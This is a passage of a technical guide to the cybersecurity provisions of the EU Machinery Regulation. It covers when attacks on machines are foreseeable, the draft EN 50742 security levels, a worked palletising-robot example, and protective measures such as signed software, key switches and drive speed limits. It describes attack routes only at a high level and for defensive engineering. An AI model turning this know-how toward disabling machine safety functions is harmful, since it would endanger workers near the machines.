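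The guide will carry weight even though it has no legal force. *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*, from the European construction equipment association CECE, reports that the Commission acknowledged it as the main tool for clarifying grey areas. *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (KANBrief, 2025), by Jonas Stein of the German accident insurers' research institute IFA and Arne Sonnenburg of BAuA, goes further and treats the guide as the interpretation of the Regulation. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but an inspector will probably start from the guide, so a manufacturer who departs from it should be ready to explain why.

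The *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by CEMA, the European farm machinery association, warns that manufacturers, authorities and notified bodies will interpret the new requirements differently, leading to different levels of safety across the EU. Industry associations had an interest in making this argument because they wanted the cybersecurity provisions to apply only from December 2027. But Stein and Sonnenburg, who have no such interest, also describe finding a consensus on socially acceptable risk as an unsolved problem.

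### What the safety standards require

Engineers faced a version of this question before the Regulation existed. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as the refinery attacked with Triton. ISO/TR 22100-4 gives machine builders guidance on cybersecurity. IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023) deals with security threats to the safety-related control systems of machines.

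| Document | Clause | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-1 (2010) | 7.4.2.3 | Determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action" | Requirement ("shall") |
| IEC 61508-1 (2010) | 7.4.2.3, 7.5.2.2 | If such action is reasonably foreseeable, analyse the security threats; if there are threats, analyse the vulnerabilities | Recommendation ("should") |
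| IEC 61511-1 (2016) | 8.2.4 | Carry out a security risk assessment of the safety system, covering intentional attacks, their consequences and their likelihood | Requirement ("shall") |
| ISO/TR 22100-4 (2018) | Whole document | Identify and address security threats that can affect the safety of a machine | Guidance only |
| IEC TS 63074 (2023) | 6.2, 6.3 | Protection against corruption, and countermeasures | Voluntary technical specification |

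Like the Regulation, IEC 61508 uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" without explaining when malevolent action meets that description. An engineer who decides that sabotage of a machine is not foreseeable has no reason to carry out the threat analysis, and even if the engineer decides that it is foreseeable, the standard only recommends the analysis. The table describes the second edition. IEC committees have worked on a third for several years, so a designer should check which edition is current before relying on these clauses.

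IEC 61511 requires a security assessment for every safety system in its scope, whether or not an attack is reasonably foreseeable. The assessment must include the likelihood of an attack. Assessing the threats first is better for machines too, because a manufacturer that decides what is foreseeable before looking at them is guessing.

According to UNM's summary, ISO/TR 22100-4 starts by distinguishing the reasonably foreseeable risks addressed by the basic principles of machine safety from the intentional malicious acts addressed by cybersecurity. The Regulation, adopted five years after that report, combines the two ideas in one phrase. The report's practical advice remains useful because it treats a machine's vulnerability as dependent on direct and indirect access to its information systems. UNM suggests that manufacturers first ask whether the machine needs a connection at all, whether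 the connection has to be permanent, whether anyone monitors it, and whether read-only access would be enough.

IEC TS 63074 is the closest of the four to the Regulation's subject, and CENELEC adopted it for Europe in February 2024. But it is not a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer who follows it still has to show separately that the machine meets the essential requirements.

None of these documents binds a manufacturer under the Regulation, but they are evidence of what competent engineers think about. A general safety standard has included malevolent action among the circumstances to consider since 2010, so in 2027 it will be hard to argue that the idea of an attack on a control system was unforeseeable.

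### Four tests on one open port

Suppose the cheese slicer has a remote maintenance port that anyone can reach over the internet through a mobile router. The port has no password, and whoever connects can load new programs into the controller, including the safety program. The manufacturer sells the machine in March 2027. There are four possible tests for whether an attempt to disable the interlock through this port is reasonably foreseeable.

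One test is whether something like the attempt has happened before. This test rests on facts, but the answer depends on how closely the earlier case has to match. If only attacks on packaging machines count, there is no well-documented case. If the category is "industrial equipment reachable through weak remote access", the Norwegian dam is an example, and Triton shows that attackers have also targeted safety controllers. A narrow category would also benefit an industry that fails to recognise attacks. Past cases can prove that an attempt was foreseeable, but a lack of them is much weaker evidence that it was not.

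**Published vulnerabilities.** A manufacturer might be expected to foresee attacks on flaws that are already public. It can check its components against databases such as CVE, which list known flaws, mostly by product. But this check can miss the open port, which works as designed and may not be listed in any database if the manufacturer set it up itself. The test gives the right answer only if it also covers known types of weakness. CWE, a public catalogue of such types, has an entry for critical functions that lack authentication, and the port matches it exactly. DGUV's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026), which sets out how German accident insurers' test bodies examine protection against corruption, already uses CWE terms to describe flaws.

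**Attacker capability.** Under this test, whether an attempt is foreseeable depends on what an attacker would need. An attack through the open port needs only a scanning tool to find the port and the programming software that technicians use, so it is clearly foreseeable. Unlike the other tests, this one also helps the manufacturer decide when the machine is protected enough. Each protective measure raises the skill, access and time that the next attack requires, until the remaining attacks are beyond anyone the manufacturer could reasonably expect. The test's weakness is that it ignores motive. Even if many people could attack a cheese slicer, a manufacturer will say that nobody wants to.

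**Severity alone** is a poor test of whether an attack is reasonably foreseeable. If every attack that could end in an amputated hand counted, the manufacturer would not have to guess attackers' motives. But an attack through an open port and one that relies on a bribed chip designer would count equally, and the word "foreseeable" would have no effect. Annex III already accounts for severity in the condition "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", since it defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury. Severity is more useful at the start of the assessment. KANBrief describes the approach emerging from the revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment. The manufacturer first identifies the hazards as if the machine had no protective measures, then adds the measures, and then protects them against corruption.

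Every test except the narrowest version of the incident test gives the same answer for the open port. European trade unions would add that the manufacturer had plenty of notice. According to IBF Solutions, they opposed postponing the cybersecurity provisions, arguing that hazards from remote access have been known since the 2006 Directive.

The tests give different answers once the manufacturer improves the design. Suppose each technician now has a personal login, the connection is encrypted, and the controller accepts a new safety program only while someone turns a key on the machine. Under the severity test, an attack is as foreseeable as before. Under the incident test, an attack is still foreseeable if someone has left the key turned, because that helped the Triton attackers. Under the capability test, an attack is hard to expect if the intruder needs a stolen login and a person at the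 machine, but not if a stolen login and a forgotten key are enough. A careful designer would therefore make the controller stop the machine or sound an alarm when somebody leaves the key turned.

Attacker capability is the best main test of whether an attempt is reasonably foreseeable, and past incidents and published weaknesses are evidence of that capability. This test fits point (a), which concerns attempts, and recital 25, which limits manufacturers to proportionate measures. The draft standard EN 50742 grades threats in a similar way.

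When a designer applies the four tests to a single machine, they don't account for how many other machines share its controller. Stein and Sonnenburg point out that the failure of one lift or petrol pump is relatively uncritical, but an attack on every system with the same controller could be catastrophic. Wear almost never makes so many machines fail at once. A widely used controller is also a more attractive target, because an attacker who finds a way into one machine can use it on thousands. A manufacturer who installs the same controller across a product range should therefore expect more determined attackers than a single machine would attract.

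### Whether cheap AI-assisted attacks widen the duty

Automated attacks weaken the argument that nobody would bother with a cheese slicer, which depends on skilled attackers being scarce and choosing their targets. If software can find an exposed controller, work out an unfamiliar protocol and try the usual weaknesses with little effort, someone can attack everything that responds and may reach the slicer without knowing what it is. Most such attacks would end in a locked screen or a stopped machine, which is acceptable under point (a) if nobody is in danger, but a careless change to a controller program can also make a machine move.

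Under the capability test, more attacks become foreseeable as they take less effort to carry out. The result of the severity test stays the same, and the result of the incident test changes only after somebody has been attacked. Obscurity loses most of its value as a defence, because it worked by making attacks take longer.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests support only a moderate version of this, because nobody was defending the simulated networks. Software also cannot turn a key at the machine, so a design that requires someone on site to approve changes to the safety program is less exposed to cheap remote attacks than one that relies on a complicated protocol.

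In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands* reports the Commission's view that frontier AI models with cyber capabilities make it more urgent to implement the Act quickly and correctly. The Commission was not interpreting the Machinery Regulation, but a manufacturer that claims in 2027 that nobody could have foreseen AI-assisted attacks will have to explain why it missed this public warning.

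### The date that counts

Under Recital 26, machines should comply when the manufacturer places them on the market or when someone first puts them into service. Foreseeability should therefore depend on what a competent manufacturer could know at that time. If researchers discover a new kind of attack in 2030, a slicer sold in 2027 does not become non-compliant.

The rule applies to each machine separately. A manufacturer who designed the slicer in 2025 and still sells it in 2029 has to consider what is foreseeable in 2029, even if the design has not changed. This can be a problem for makers of long-lived product lines, whose risk assessments may be older than the attacks they should cover.

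Foreseeability depends on what the manufacturer can be expected to know on the day of sale, but it covers risks that may arise years later. A slicer may run for twenty years, and on the day of sale its manufacturer can already foresee that researchers will find flaws in its software, that buyers will be slow to install updates, and that attackers will have better tools. Under recital 32, the risk assessment should also address software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale, so the original assessment includes an update function that an intruder could use to load a false program. A manufacturer in 2027 cannot predict exactly what attackers will be able to do in 2040, and Annex III limits the duty to what the state of the art allows. But a reasonable manufacturer would at least avoid a design that is secure only as long as attackers do not improve.

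Reports from outside can turn a foreseeable flaw into a known one. KANBrief advises companies to set up an emergency contact at once using RFC 9116, which specifies a text file on a website listing whom researchers should alert. DGUV includes such a contact among the items its test bodies need for an examination. A manufacturer who learns in May that strangers can disable the interlock cannot call the attack unforeseeable when selling another slicer with the same flaw in June. Ignoring the reports would hardly help, because foreseeability depends on what a reasonable manufacturer would have known.

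The rules are less strict for slicers already sold, but the manufacturer still has to correct any machine that was defective from the start. Market surveillance authorities can also act on a machine that complied when sold if it turns out to present a risk.

A later change to a machine can also reset the date at which foreseeability is judged. A physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan is a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and significant new protective measures become necessary. Under Recital 26, the person who makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. A dairy that adds a remote-control function to its old slicer in 2031 could therefore have to answer for attacks that were foreseeable in 2031.

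## How does a manufacturer decide how much protection a machine needs?

The draft standard EN 50742 gives each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3, which determines how strong its protection must be. The level is higher if the function is easier to attack or if an attack could cause a more severe injury. A function that nothing outside the machine can reach gets level 0 and needs no extra measures, while one that strangers can reach over the internet will usually get level 3.

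### Status and limits of EN 50742

CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, circulated the draft in December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. By 5 October 2026 the national standards bodies were voting on a revised final draft, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. The final text may differ from the December draft in details such as the boundaries between levels.

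EN 50742, the standard on protecting safety functions against corruption, is late. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies set a deadline of 20 January 2026, a year before the Regulation applies. In April, the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) gave October 2026 as the target for publication and mentioned efforts to cite the standard before January 2027. EN 50742 gave no presumption of conformity while the vote was under way, because the EU can cite only a published standard.

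Manufacturers can use the method anyway, but until the EU cites the standard they must show separately that the result meets the essential requirements. This matters most for products in Part B of Annex I, whose makers need harmonised standards if they want to avoid a notified body. Part B includes logic units for safety functions, so it covers many of the safety controllers that machine builders buy.

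Besides functional safety, EN 50742 does not cover machines installed before its publication or the role of the user. It covers a machine's interfaces to external systems and services, but not those systems and services themselves. The standard therefore requires a manufacturer to protect the machine's end of a remote maintenance connection, but not the server at the other end. The draft also defines corruption as a modification of machinery data, which leaves out crafted input to a camera.

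### From the list of hazards to a security level

The draft offers two approaches. Approach A, which contains the grading method, is for manufacturers who do not use IEC 62443, the international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Approach B is for manufacturers who do.

Both routes start with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, in which the designer lists the ways the machine can hurt people and chooses safety functions to protect them. The designer then identifies the software, data and interfaces on which those functions depend. CENELEC calls data critical if manipulating it can increase a hazard. The draft defines a connection as any link that can exchange information, including a card reader, a single wire or the power supply wires. A laptop that a technician plugs in once a year also counts. The draft's example of a machine that needs no attention is a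 simple drilling machine that cannot be connected to anything.

The designer must also define the machine's security context, meaning the protection that the intended surroundings provide, such as a locked room or a separate network. Practitioners use the term in a second sense too. In *Security-Anforderungen der Maschinenverordnung* (Traxler, 2026), a presentation from the safety-component maker Pilz, the context sets out who may do what on the machine and under which conditions. For example, a maintenance technician may change parameters, while an operator may only start and stop the machine. The manufacturer can control these access rights, but it cannot ensure that the buyer keeps the room locked.

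The designer must then remove, if possible, any vulnerability that can lead to a hazardous situation, for instance by disabling a test port that only the developers needed. If a vulnerability cannot be removed, the designer mitigates it, for example by adding a login. Only what remains goes into the instructions, such as a warning never to connect the machine's internal network to an untrusted one. The order resembles the one in Annex III, where instructions also come last.

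#### Rating the attack

The designer now rates how feasible an attack on each safety function is. The draft calls the result the attack potential and suggests deriving it from three ratings:

- exposure, or how easily someone can reach the machine
- attacker capability, which covers skill, knowledge and tools
- the window of opportunity, or how long and how often an attack is possible

According to IBF Solutions, the draft's Annex B has tables for grading each of these, combining the grades and assigning a level. Annex C gives two worked examples, a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. Both annexes are informative, not mandatory, so a manufacturer can use another grading method if it can justify the result.

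"Attack potential" has almost the opposite meaning in EN 50742 from the one it has in product certification, so readers who know certification may misread it. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, derives it from factors such as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and window of opportunity. A high rating there means that the attack requires a lot from the attacker, which is good for the product. In EN 50742, a high attack potential means that the attack is easy or likely, even though KANBrief reports that the committee wanted the standard to be as compatible as possible with Common Criteria, the certification standard behind ENISA's guidance. A safety controller certified to resist "high attack potential" could therefore be installed in a machine whose own assessment uses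 the same term to mean that an attack is easy or likely.

#### Assigning the level

The draft's description of the four levels is in effect a small table. It divides injuries by severity into only two kinds, reversible ones such as a bruise and irreversible ones such as an amputation.

| Attack potential | Level if the harm is irreversible | Lowest level if the harm is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the safety system is completely isolated | 0 | 0 |
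| Low | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 |
| Significant | 3 | 2 |
| Critical | 3 | 3 |

The designer must document a level for every safety function, including the emergency stop. KANBrief reports that the accident insurers' institute IFA analysed a range of machine control systems and found that in many cases an attacker could corrupt the emergency stop remotely "with surprising ease".

The draft also requires the level of protection to correlate with the risk reduction that the safety function provides. An interlock at performance level e reduces risk more than one at performance level b, so it should presumably need stronger protection. However, the descriptions of the four protection levels do not use the performance level, so a designer who reads only those descriptions could give both interlocks the same level of protection.

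#### Selecting the measures

Each level above 0 brings a minimum set of measures for the safety function and its related interfaces.

| What the measures protect | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by people, devices and programs | Authentication | As level 1 | Unique authentication for each |
| Right to intervene | Authorisation | As level 1 | Specific privileges, for example by role |
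| Safety software and settings | Check at start-up, for example by checksum | Check at start-up and periodically | Cryptographic check at start-up and periodically |
| Start-up process | Protection, and a check at start-up | As level 1 | Secure boot, for example with signatures |
| Messages | Integrity check | As level 1 | Cryptographic protocols that reject altered or replayed messages |
| Input data | Rejection of values outside set limits | Also checks of format, syntax and meaning | Strict checks that also consider context and protocol |
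| Origin of new safety software | No requirement | Check at installation, for example by signature | Check at installation by cryptographic signature |
| Hardware | Detection of tampering, for example by a seal | As level 1 | As level 1 |

The biggest practical difference between levels 1 and 2 is that level 2 checks where new safety software comes from. At level 1, anyone with the right password can load their own program, and the controller will accept it if its checksum is correct. The checksum can reveal that a file is damaged, but it doesn't stop an intruder, who can calculate a new checksum for an altered program. Level 1 is therefore suitable only where few people can reach the login.

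None of the levels requires the machine to keep working during an attack, which is consistent with the reading of "withstand" under which a safe stop is enough. Security measures must not impair the safety function, and the draft's example is cryptography that slows it down. If a robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop after someone opens a gate, and designers assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, the gate has to be at least 0.8 metres from the robot's reach. If encryption adds 50 milliseconds to the stopping time, the required distance grows by 8 centimetres. A manufacturer who adds encryption to an existing design without remeasuring the response time may leave the gate too close.

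### Approach B and the levels of IEC 62443

Approach B uses three parts of IEC 62443. Part 3-3 covers complete control systems, and Part 4-2 covers components such as controllers. Part 4-1 covers how a company develops secure products, from specifying security requirements to testing and handling reported flaws, and all of it applies to the manufacturer's development process. The process clause of Approach A is much shorter and consists mainly of a flowchart of the risk assessment.

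IEC 62443 also has security levels, but each describes the strength of the attacker a system should resist. The wording in the middle column closely follows the series, while the examples are illustrative.

| Security level | Attacker or event | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | A technician opens the wrong controller and changes a setting |
| 2 | Intentional violation by simple means, with few resources, generic skills and low motivation | A stranger tries factory passwords |
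| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation | A criminal group studies a particular controller |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to control systems and high motivation | A state-backed team, such as the one accused of the Triton attack |

Users of IEC 62443 normally choose a target security level by considering who might attack. ESCG (2023), a threat and risk analysis for European rail traffic management, derives the level from the types of attacker and their resources and knowledge. Approach B in the draft of EN 50742 skips this step. It sets level 2 for authentication, control over use, system integrity and availability, level 1 for restricting data flow and responding to events, and no level for confidentiality. Only a few listed requirements apply within each level, and only to safety functions.

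A safety-related security level of 3 means that a safety function is easy to attack and needs the strongest measures in the draft, whereas an IEC 62443 level of 3 means that a system can resist a skilled attacker with moderate resources. Under Approach B, even a machine that faces the internet needs only level 2, which in IEC 62443 is meant to resist attackers with simple means.

CENELEC treats the two approaches as equally valid, but they can lead to different results. For a machine with an isolated safety system, Approach A adds nothing, while Approach B still requires level 2. For an internet-facing machine, Approach A requires cryptographic protection of messages, which IEC 62443-3-3 requires for systems only at level 3 and above. The component standard, Part 4-2, reduces this difference because it already requires controllers to authenticate communication at level 2.

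The levels in Approach B are capability levels, which describe what a product can do when it is configured properly. The Polish energy sites had controllers that could check signatures, but nobody had turned the check on, so it gave no protection. A machine builder that buys components with the right certificate still has to make sure their security features are active on delivery.

A component can also fall short of the required level if the rest of the machine makes up for it, provided the component's instructions explain what is missing. System certificates already work in a similar way. Automation World's *Beckhoff Products Meet Growing CRA and Machinery Regulations* reports that the automation company Beckhoff obtained Part 3-3 certificates for three typical system designs, whose individual devices need not have their own. Beckhoff is also helping to develop a European version of the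 series. The December draft cites the 2018 and 2019 editions by date, so a later edition would not replace them automatically.

### A palletising robot cell

Suppose a robot inside a fence lifts 25-kilogram sacks of flour from a conveyor and stacks them on pallets. One safety function, an interlock, cuts power to the robot's motors if someone opens the gate during automatic operation. Another, a safe-speed limit, applies when a technician works inside the fence with the robot in manual mode. It stops the arm if it moves faster than 250 millimetres per second, the usual limit for such work. At that speed, the technician can normally step aside. At 2 metres per second, the arm moves eight times as fast and carries 64 times the energy.

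The manufacturer's engineers can reach the cell from their office through a router. Such maintenance access is an obvious place to look first, since its purpose is to let people change things. A German rail working group chose the maintenance interface of a train's door control for the risk analysis in its *Abschlussbericht AK Wartungsschnittstelle* because users of that interface can update the software or change the configuration.

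The designer starts with the items that the two safety functions depend on. The safety program, the controller's built-in software, the 250-millimetre value and the setting that assigns an input to the gate switch are all critical. The file with the stacking pattern is also critical if the fence was placed according to the pattern and nothing else limits the arm, but not if a separate safety function keeps the arm inside the fence.

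The interfaces include the router, the programming port in the control cabinet, a USB socket on the operator panel, the cable to the teach pendant and a link to the warehouse computer. The link carries only pallet orders, but it is still a connection under the draft.

Both safety functions protect against crushing or a blow to the head, so the harm is irreversible. The gradings below are illustrative, and another designer might reach different ones using the tables in Annex B.

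| Design | Exposure | Capability an attacker needs | Window | Attack potential | Level for the speed limit | Level for the gate interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Router always on, shared password, safety settings open to remote changes | Very high | Low | Unlimited | Critical | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Router on for an hour after someone turns a key at the cell, personal logins, safety settings still open to remote changes | Medium | Medium | Short | Moderate | 2 | 2 |
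| 3. Safety settings open to changes only through a port in a locked cabinet, gate interlock on a separate relay without a data connection | Low for the speed limit, none for the interlock | Medium, and presence on site | Short | Low for the speed limit, none for the interlock | 1 | 0 |

In designs 1 and 2, both functions have the same level because one safety controller runs both, so an intruder who reaches one setting can probably reach the other.

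The designer has to rate the window of opportunity by how long someone can reach the setting, whether or not anybody is in danger at that moment. A technician may be inside the fence for only two hours a month, but an intruder can change the speed limit from 250 to 2,000 millimetres per second on any day, and the false value will still be there when the technician next goes in.

Design 3 has the lowest levels because it removes the remote path to the safety settings, but an engineer has to travel to the customer to change the speed limit. Remote diagnosis is still possible, and so are remote changes to the ordinary program, because the speed limit and the interlock protect people even if that program does something wrong. This design suits many manufacturers, since they rarely need to change a safety setting after commissioning.

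The designer should check whether the relay in design 3 is isolated. After someone closes the gate, the relay needs a reset before the robot can start. If the reset signal comes from the ordinary controller, that single wire connects the relay to the network indirectly, and level 0 is wrong. An intruder may then be able to reset the interlock and start the robot while a person is still inside the closed gate. Wiring the reset button directly to the relay, at a spot with a clear view of the cell, avoids this.

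Double counting can also produce a level that is too low. In design 2, the key and the personal logins help reduce the attack potential from critical to moderate. The designer may then count the same logins as the authentication that level 2 requires. This is acceptable only if the logins are strong enough to justify the lower rating. Any measure the designer uses to lower the rating becomes critical to safety and needs to be protected as carefully as the setting behind it.

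Under Approach B, the system requirements are the same for all three designs. This suits a manufacturer who already works to IEC 62443 and does not want to argue about gradings, but separating the interlock from the network counts for less.

### Three claims behind the method

The introduction to the December draft explains the method's design in three short statements. Each is partly correct but needs qualification.

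#### Vulnerabilities and new hazards

The first claim is that vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards. Stein and Sonnenburg reason in KANBrief that because the designer lists the hazards before adding protective measures, an attacker who disables a measure only exposes a hazard already on the list. The palletising cell's moving arm, for example, can crush someone whether or not anyone attacks the cell.

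The claim holds only if the list covers everything the machine can physically do. A designer who knows that the program never moves the arm faster than 1 metre per second may not list thrown sacks. A sack released upward at 45 degrees at that speed lands about 10 centimetres away, ignoring the height of its fall. If the motors can reach 5 metres per second, the same sack flies about 2.5 metres, perhaps over the fence. Similarly, the settings that Quarta and colleagues prepared for their robot arm could have wrecked it, creating a hazard from broken pieces that does not exist in normal operation.

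The introduction says that an attack could take a machine "outside safe parameters". The statement about new hazards is therefore best read as an instruction to the designer to list hazards based on what the motors, valves and structure allow. If a hazard is left off the list only because the ordinary program prevents it, an attack can bring it back.

#### Whether anyone can predict an attack

The second claim is that nobody can predict how likely someone is to maliciously try to exploit a vulnerability. This is mostly true for a single machine, such as a palletising cell, because nobody has a useful record of attacks on such machines and attackers change their targets.

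A manufacturer can predict some attacks better than others. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by FIRST, an association of incident response teams, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published software flaw within 30 days. The estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it does not give the risk to a particular machine. If a port is open to the internet, however, a manufacturer can predict quite well that automated scanners will find it and that somebody will try common passwords. Attempts are hardest to predict for machines that few people can reach.

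CENELEC turns the claim into a rule, under which the "likelihood of being a target/victim shall not be relevant" to the threat assessment. The draft then requires designers to use the likelihood of a successful attack when they assign a level. These two provisions look contradictory, but they fit together if the yearly risk has three factors:

**risk per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that success injures someone**

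The rule leaves out the first factor, how often attacks are attempted. Attack potential mainly describes the second, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the distinction between reversible and irreversible harm roughly accounts for the consequences. A designer can compare two designs of the same machine without knowing how often it will be attacked. If design 3 reduces the chance of success from 50% to 1%, it makes successful attacks on the cell 50 times rarer, whether there is one attempt every ten years or every thousand years.

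The draft's wording does not maintain this separation. It describes a moderate attack potential as one where an attack has "a reasonable likelihood of occurring", and a critical one as an attack that is almost guaranteed to occur. Those phrases describe how likely an attempt is, which the designer is supposed to ignore. A manufacturer could use them to argue that nobody is likely to attack a flour mill's robot, and so claim a lower level. The drafters could prevent this by referring to the likelihood that an attempted attack would succeed.

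If the number of attempts is left out, a designer cannot tell whether level 2 makes an attack more or less likely to injure someone than a random fault. At the weak end of performance level d, about nine interlocks in a thousand fail dangerously each year. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, one attempt per cell every ten years would defeat about one interlock in a thousand each year, and one attempt per cell every thousand years would defeat one in a hundred thousand. Without a figure for attempts, nobody can add the two risks or show that they are in proportion.

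Even so, the rule is sensible, because manufacturers have an interest in believing that nobody would attack their machines, and an assessor could not disprove a low estimate. The Regulation limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable attempts, so following the rule may sometimes lead a manufacturer to do more than the law requires, but it will not lead it to do less.

#### Risk as impact on functional safety

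The third claim is that risk can be assessed only by its impact on functional safety. If this meant that only the consequences count, it would contradict the rest of the method, because the draft assigns different levels to attacks that can have the same effect on the gate interlock, such as one through an open port and one that needs a key, a login and a visit to the factory.

More plausibly, the claim limits which kinds of consequence count. Lost production and stolen data would then not affect the level, which matches the Regulation's concern with hazardous situations. But "functional safety" is still too narrow, because people can get hurt while every safety function works. The false display in the laboratory attack on the teach pendant is an example.

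The body of the draft is broader than its introduction, requiring designers to identify and protect all accessible interfaces that can affect the machine's safety. The machine must record interventions that include changes to operator panels that can create hazards and changes to software that displays safety instructions. But a display is usually not a safety function, so Approach A gives it no level and no minimum set of measures. The maker of the palletising cell could meet every requirement for the gate interlock and the speed limit and still have to decide alone how well to protect the screen that shows a technician whether the robot is in manual mode. A cautious manufacturer would give that screen the same level as the speed limit, because the technician relies on both before stepping inside the fence.

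## Which technical measures keep control logic safe under attack?

The most dependable measure is to put a machine's safety functions on separate hardware that no attacker can reach through a network. Connected machines usually need other measures, including physical locks on program changes, signed software, authenticated commands, and speed limits that hold even when an intruder controls the ordinary program. All of them require money or time, and some create new dangers if the designer applies them carelessly.

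### Separate hardware

A separate relay, like the one in the third design of the palletising cell, keeps the gate interlock out of a remote intruder's reach. But a relay cannot measure speed or store a setting, so many machines also need a safety controller.

A separate safety controller is most vulnerable through the signals it accepts from outside. A good rule is to let the ordinary program make a safety function stricter but never looser. Suppose the cheese slicer's safety controller holds a fixed maximum of 900 revolutions per minute, and the ordinary program can request a lower limit for soft cheese. If the safety controller always applies the lower figure, a request for 5,000 leaves the limit at 900. An intruder can still cost the dairy money by slowing the slicer, but this injures nobody.

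Controllers that run both programs in one housing rely on their operating software to keep the programs apart. A flaw in that software may let an intruder get from one program to the other. This design needs less wiring, but the manufacturer has to trust and patch more software.

The same choice arises for networks. Many fieldbuses, the networks that link a controller to its sensors and drives, rely on a protected zone with a firewall at the edge and no security inside. According to Beckmann, Essler and colleagues (2026), in *Built‑in Cybersecurity*, this can work while the cables stay in a locked cabinet, but it becomes difficult when they run through a whole plant within reach of staff. Encryption in every device avoids the problem, but it slows the network and adds certificates that someone must renew. The paper promotes the EtherCAT fieldbus, so Beckmann and colleagues have an interest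 in stressing the drawbacks of the alternatives. Their own suggestions are inexpensive, though. The controller can disable unused ports and rewrite the settings of every field device at start-up, which erases any changes made while the machine was off. They admit that not all controllers disable unused ports by default.

### Write protection and signed software

*SRLR* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting altered control logic, describes several ways attackers can change a controller's program or built-in software, each of which needs a different barrier.

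| Route | Main barrier | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An engineering workstation that an intruder controls | A key switch on the machine that blocks program changes | Changes made while the key is turned |
| A memory card | A signature check before the controller accepts the software | Software signed with a stolen key |
| A debug port on the circuit board | Disabling the port before delivery | An attacker who swaps the whole board |
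| A supplier's update | The supplier's signature | Malicious code that the supplier signed unknowingly |

The protection a key switch gives depends on its wiring. If turning the key closes the circuit that the memory chip needs for writing, software cannot override the switch. If the controller's software only reads the key's position, a flaw in that software may let an intruder bypass the switch. The Triton attackers needed no such flaw because somebody had left the key turned. A key that springs back when released cannot be left turned, but every change to the safety program then requires a person at the machine.

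A digital signature protects software that passes through places the manufacturer does not control. The manufacturer's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a private key. The controller holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The controller calculates the fingerprint of the program it received and compares it with the signed fingerprint. If an intruder has changed even one instruction, the fingerprints differ and the controller rejects the program.

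Secure start-up applies the same check each time the machine is switched on. The chip maker fixes a small piece of code in the hardware so that nobody can alter it. This code checks the start-up program, which checks the operating software, which checks the safety program. For its highest level of protection, CENELEC suggests that a failed check should lead either to the safe state or to a return to an earlier version.

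An attacker could reinstall an earlier version of the control program, which still has a valid signature, to bring back a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. A counter that only increases can block versions below a set number, but a faulty update may then leave the machine with no program it is allowed to run. One compromise is to raise the counter only after the new version has run properly for some weeks.

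A signature also proves only where a program came from, so the controller will accept signed guard logic even if the engineer wrote it backwards. A manufacturer that loses its private key cannot update machines that may run for another twenty years, so it is sensible to install a second public key before delivery and keep the matching private key locked away.

### Authenticated commands and limits in the drive

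An attacker can alter commands on their way to the motor without changing any software. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) describes a device inserted into the cable between a controller and a drive that changes the commanded speed and can falsify the speed reported back. The attacker needs physical access to the cable but no password.

Older results suggest that weak protection of this traffic was common. *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022) tested 18 protocols used by 21 controllers from leading vendors, all running the latest software of the time. The researchers could work out the sensitive contents of messages in all 18 protocols. *Security Issues on the OpenPLC project and corresponding solutions* (2025) found that a popular open-source controller had an unprotected channel to its users, which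 let an attacker change the control logic unnoticed. The researchers released a version that encrypts the channel and the stored data.

Authentication lets a drive reject commands that did not come from its controller. It does not help if an intruder has taken over the controller, because the intruder's commands then pass authentication.

Speed limits in the drive cover that case. Many modern drives have a safety circuit that measures the motor's speed and cuts off the torque if it exceeds a stored maximum. If the palletising robot's ordinary controller commands 2 metres per second while a technician is inside the fence, the drive stops the arm when it exceeds the limit of 250 millimetres per second. The drive must measure the speed through its own sensor, since a report that has passed through the ordinary network may be false, and nobody who can send speed commands should be able to change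 the stored maximum.

Some limits need no electronics. A relief valve caps the pressure in a cylinder whatever the program commands, and a smaller motor cannot deliver a crushing force. But these limits apply to every job, so a customer who later needs more speed or force has to rebuild the machine.

### From checksum to authentication code

Safety signals increasingly share cables and radio links with ordinary data. Designers treat such a link as a "black channel", assuming nothing about its reliability and leaving the safety devices at each end to detect errors. IEC 61784-3, *Industrial communication networks* (2021), is the general standard for the protocols these devices use, and it covers errors such as corruption, loss, delay, repetition and messages from the wrong sender.

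According to PROFINET University's *PROFIsafe Profile*, a receiver using the PROFIsafe protocol checks a running number, a timer, a codename for the two devices and a checksum. If any check fails, the receiver declares the communication failed and the machine goes to its safe state.

#### The arithmetic of a checksum

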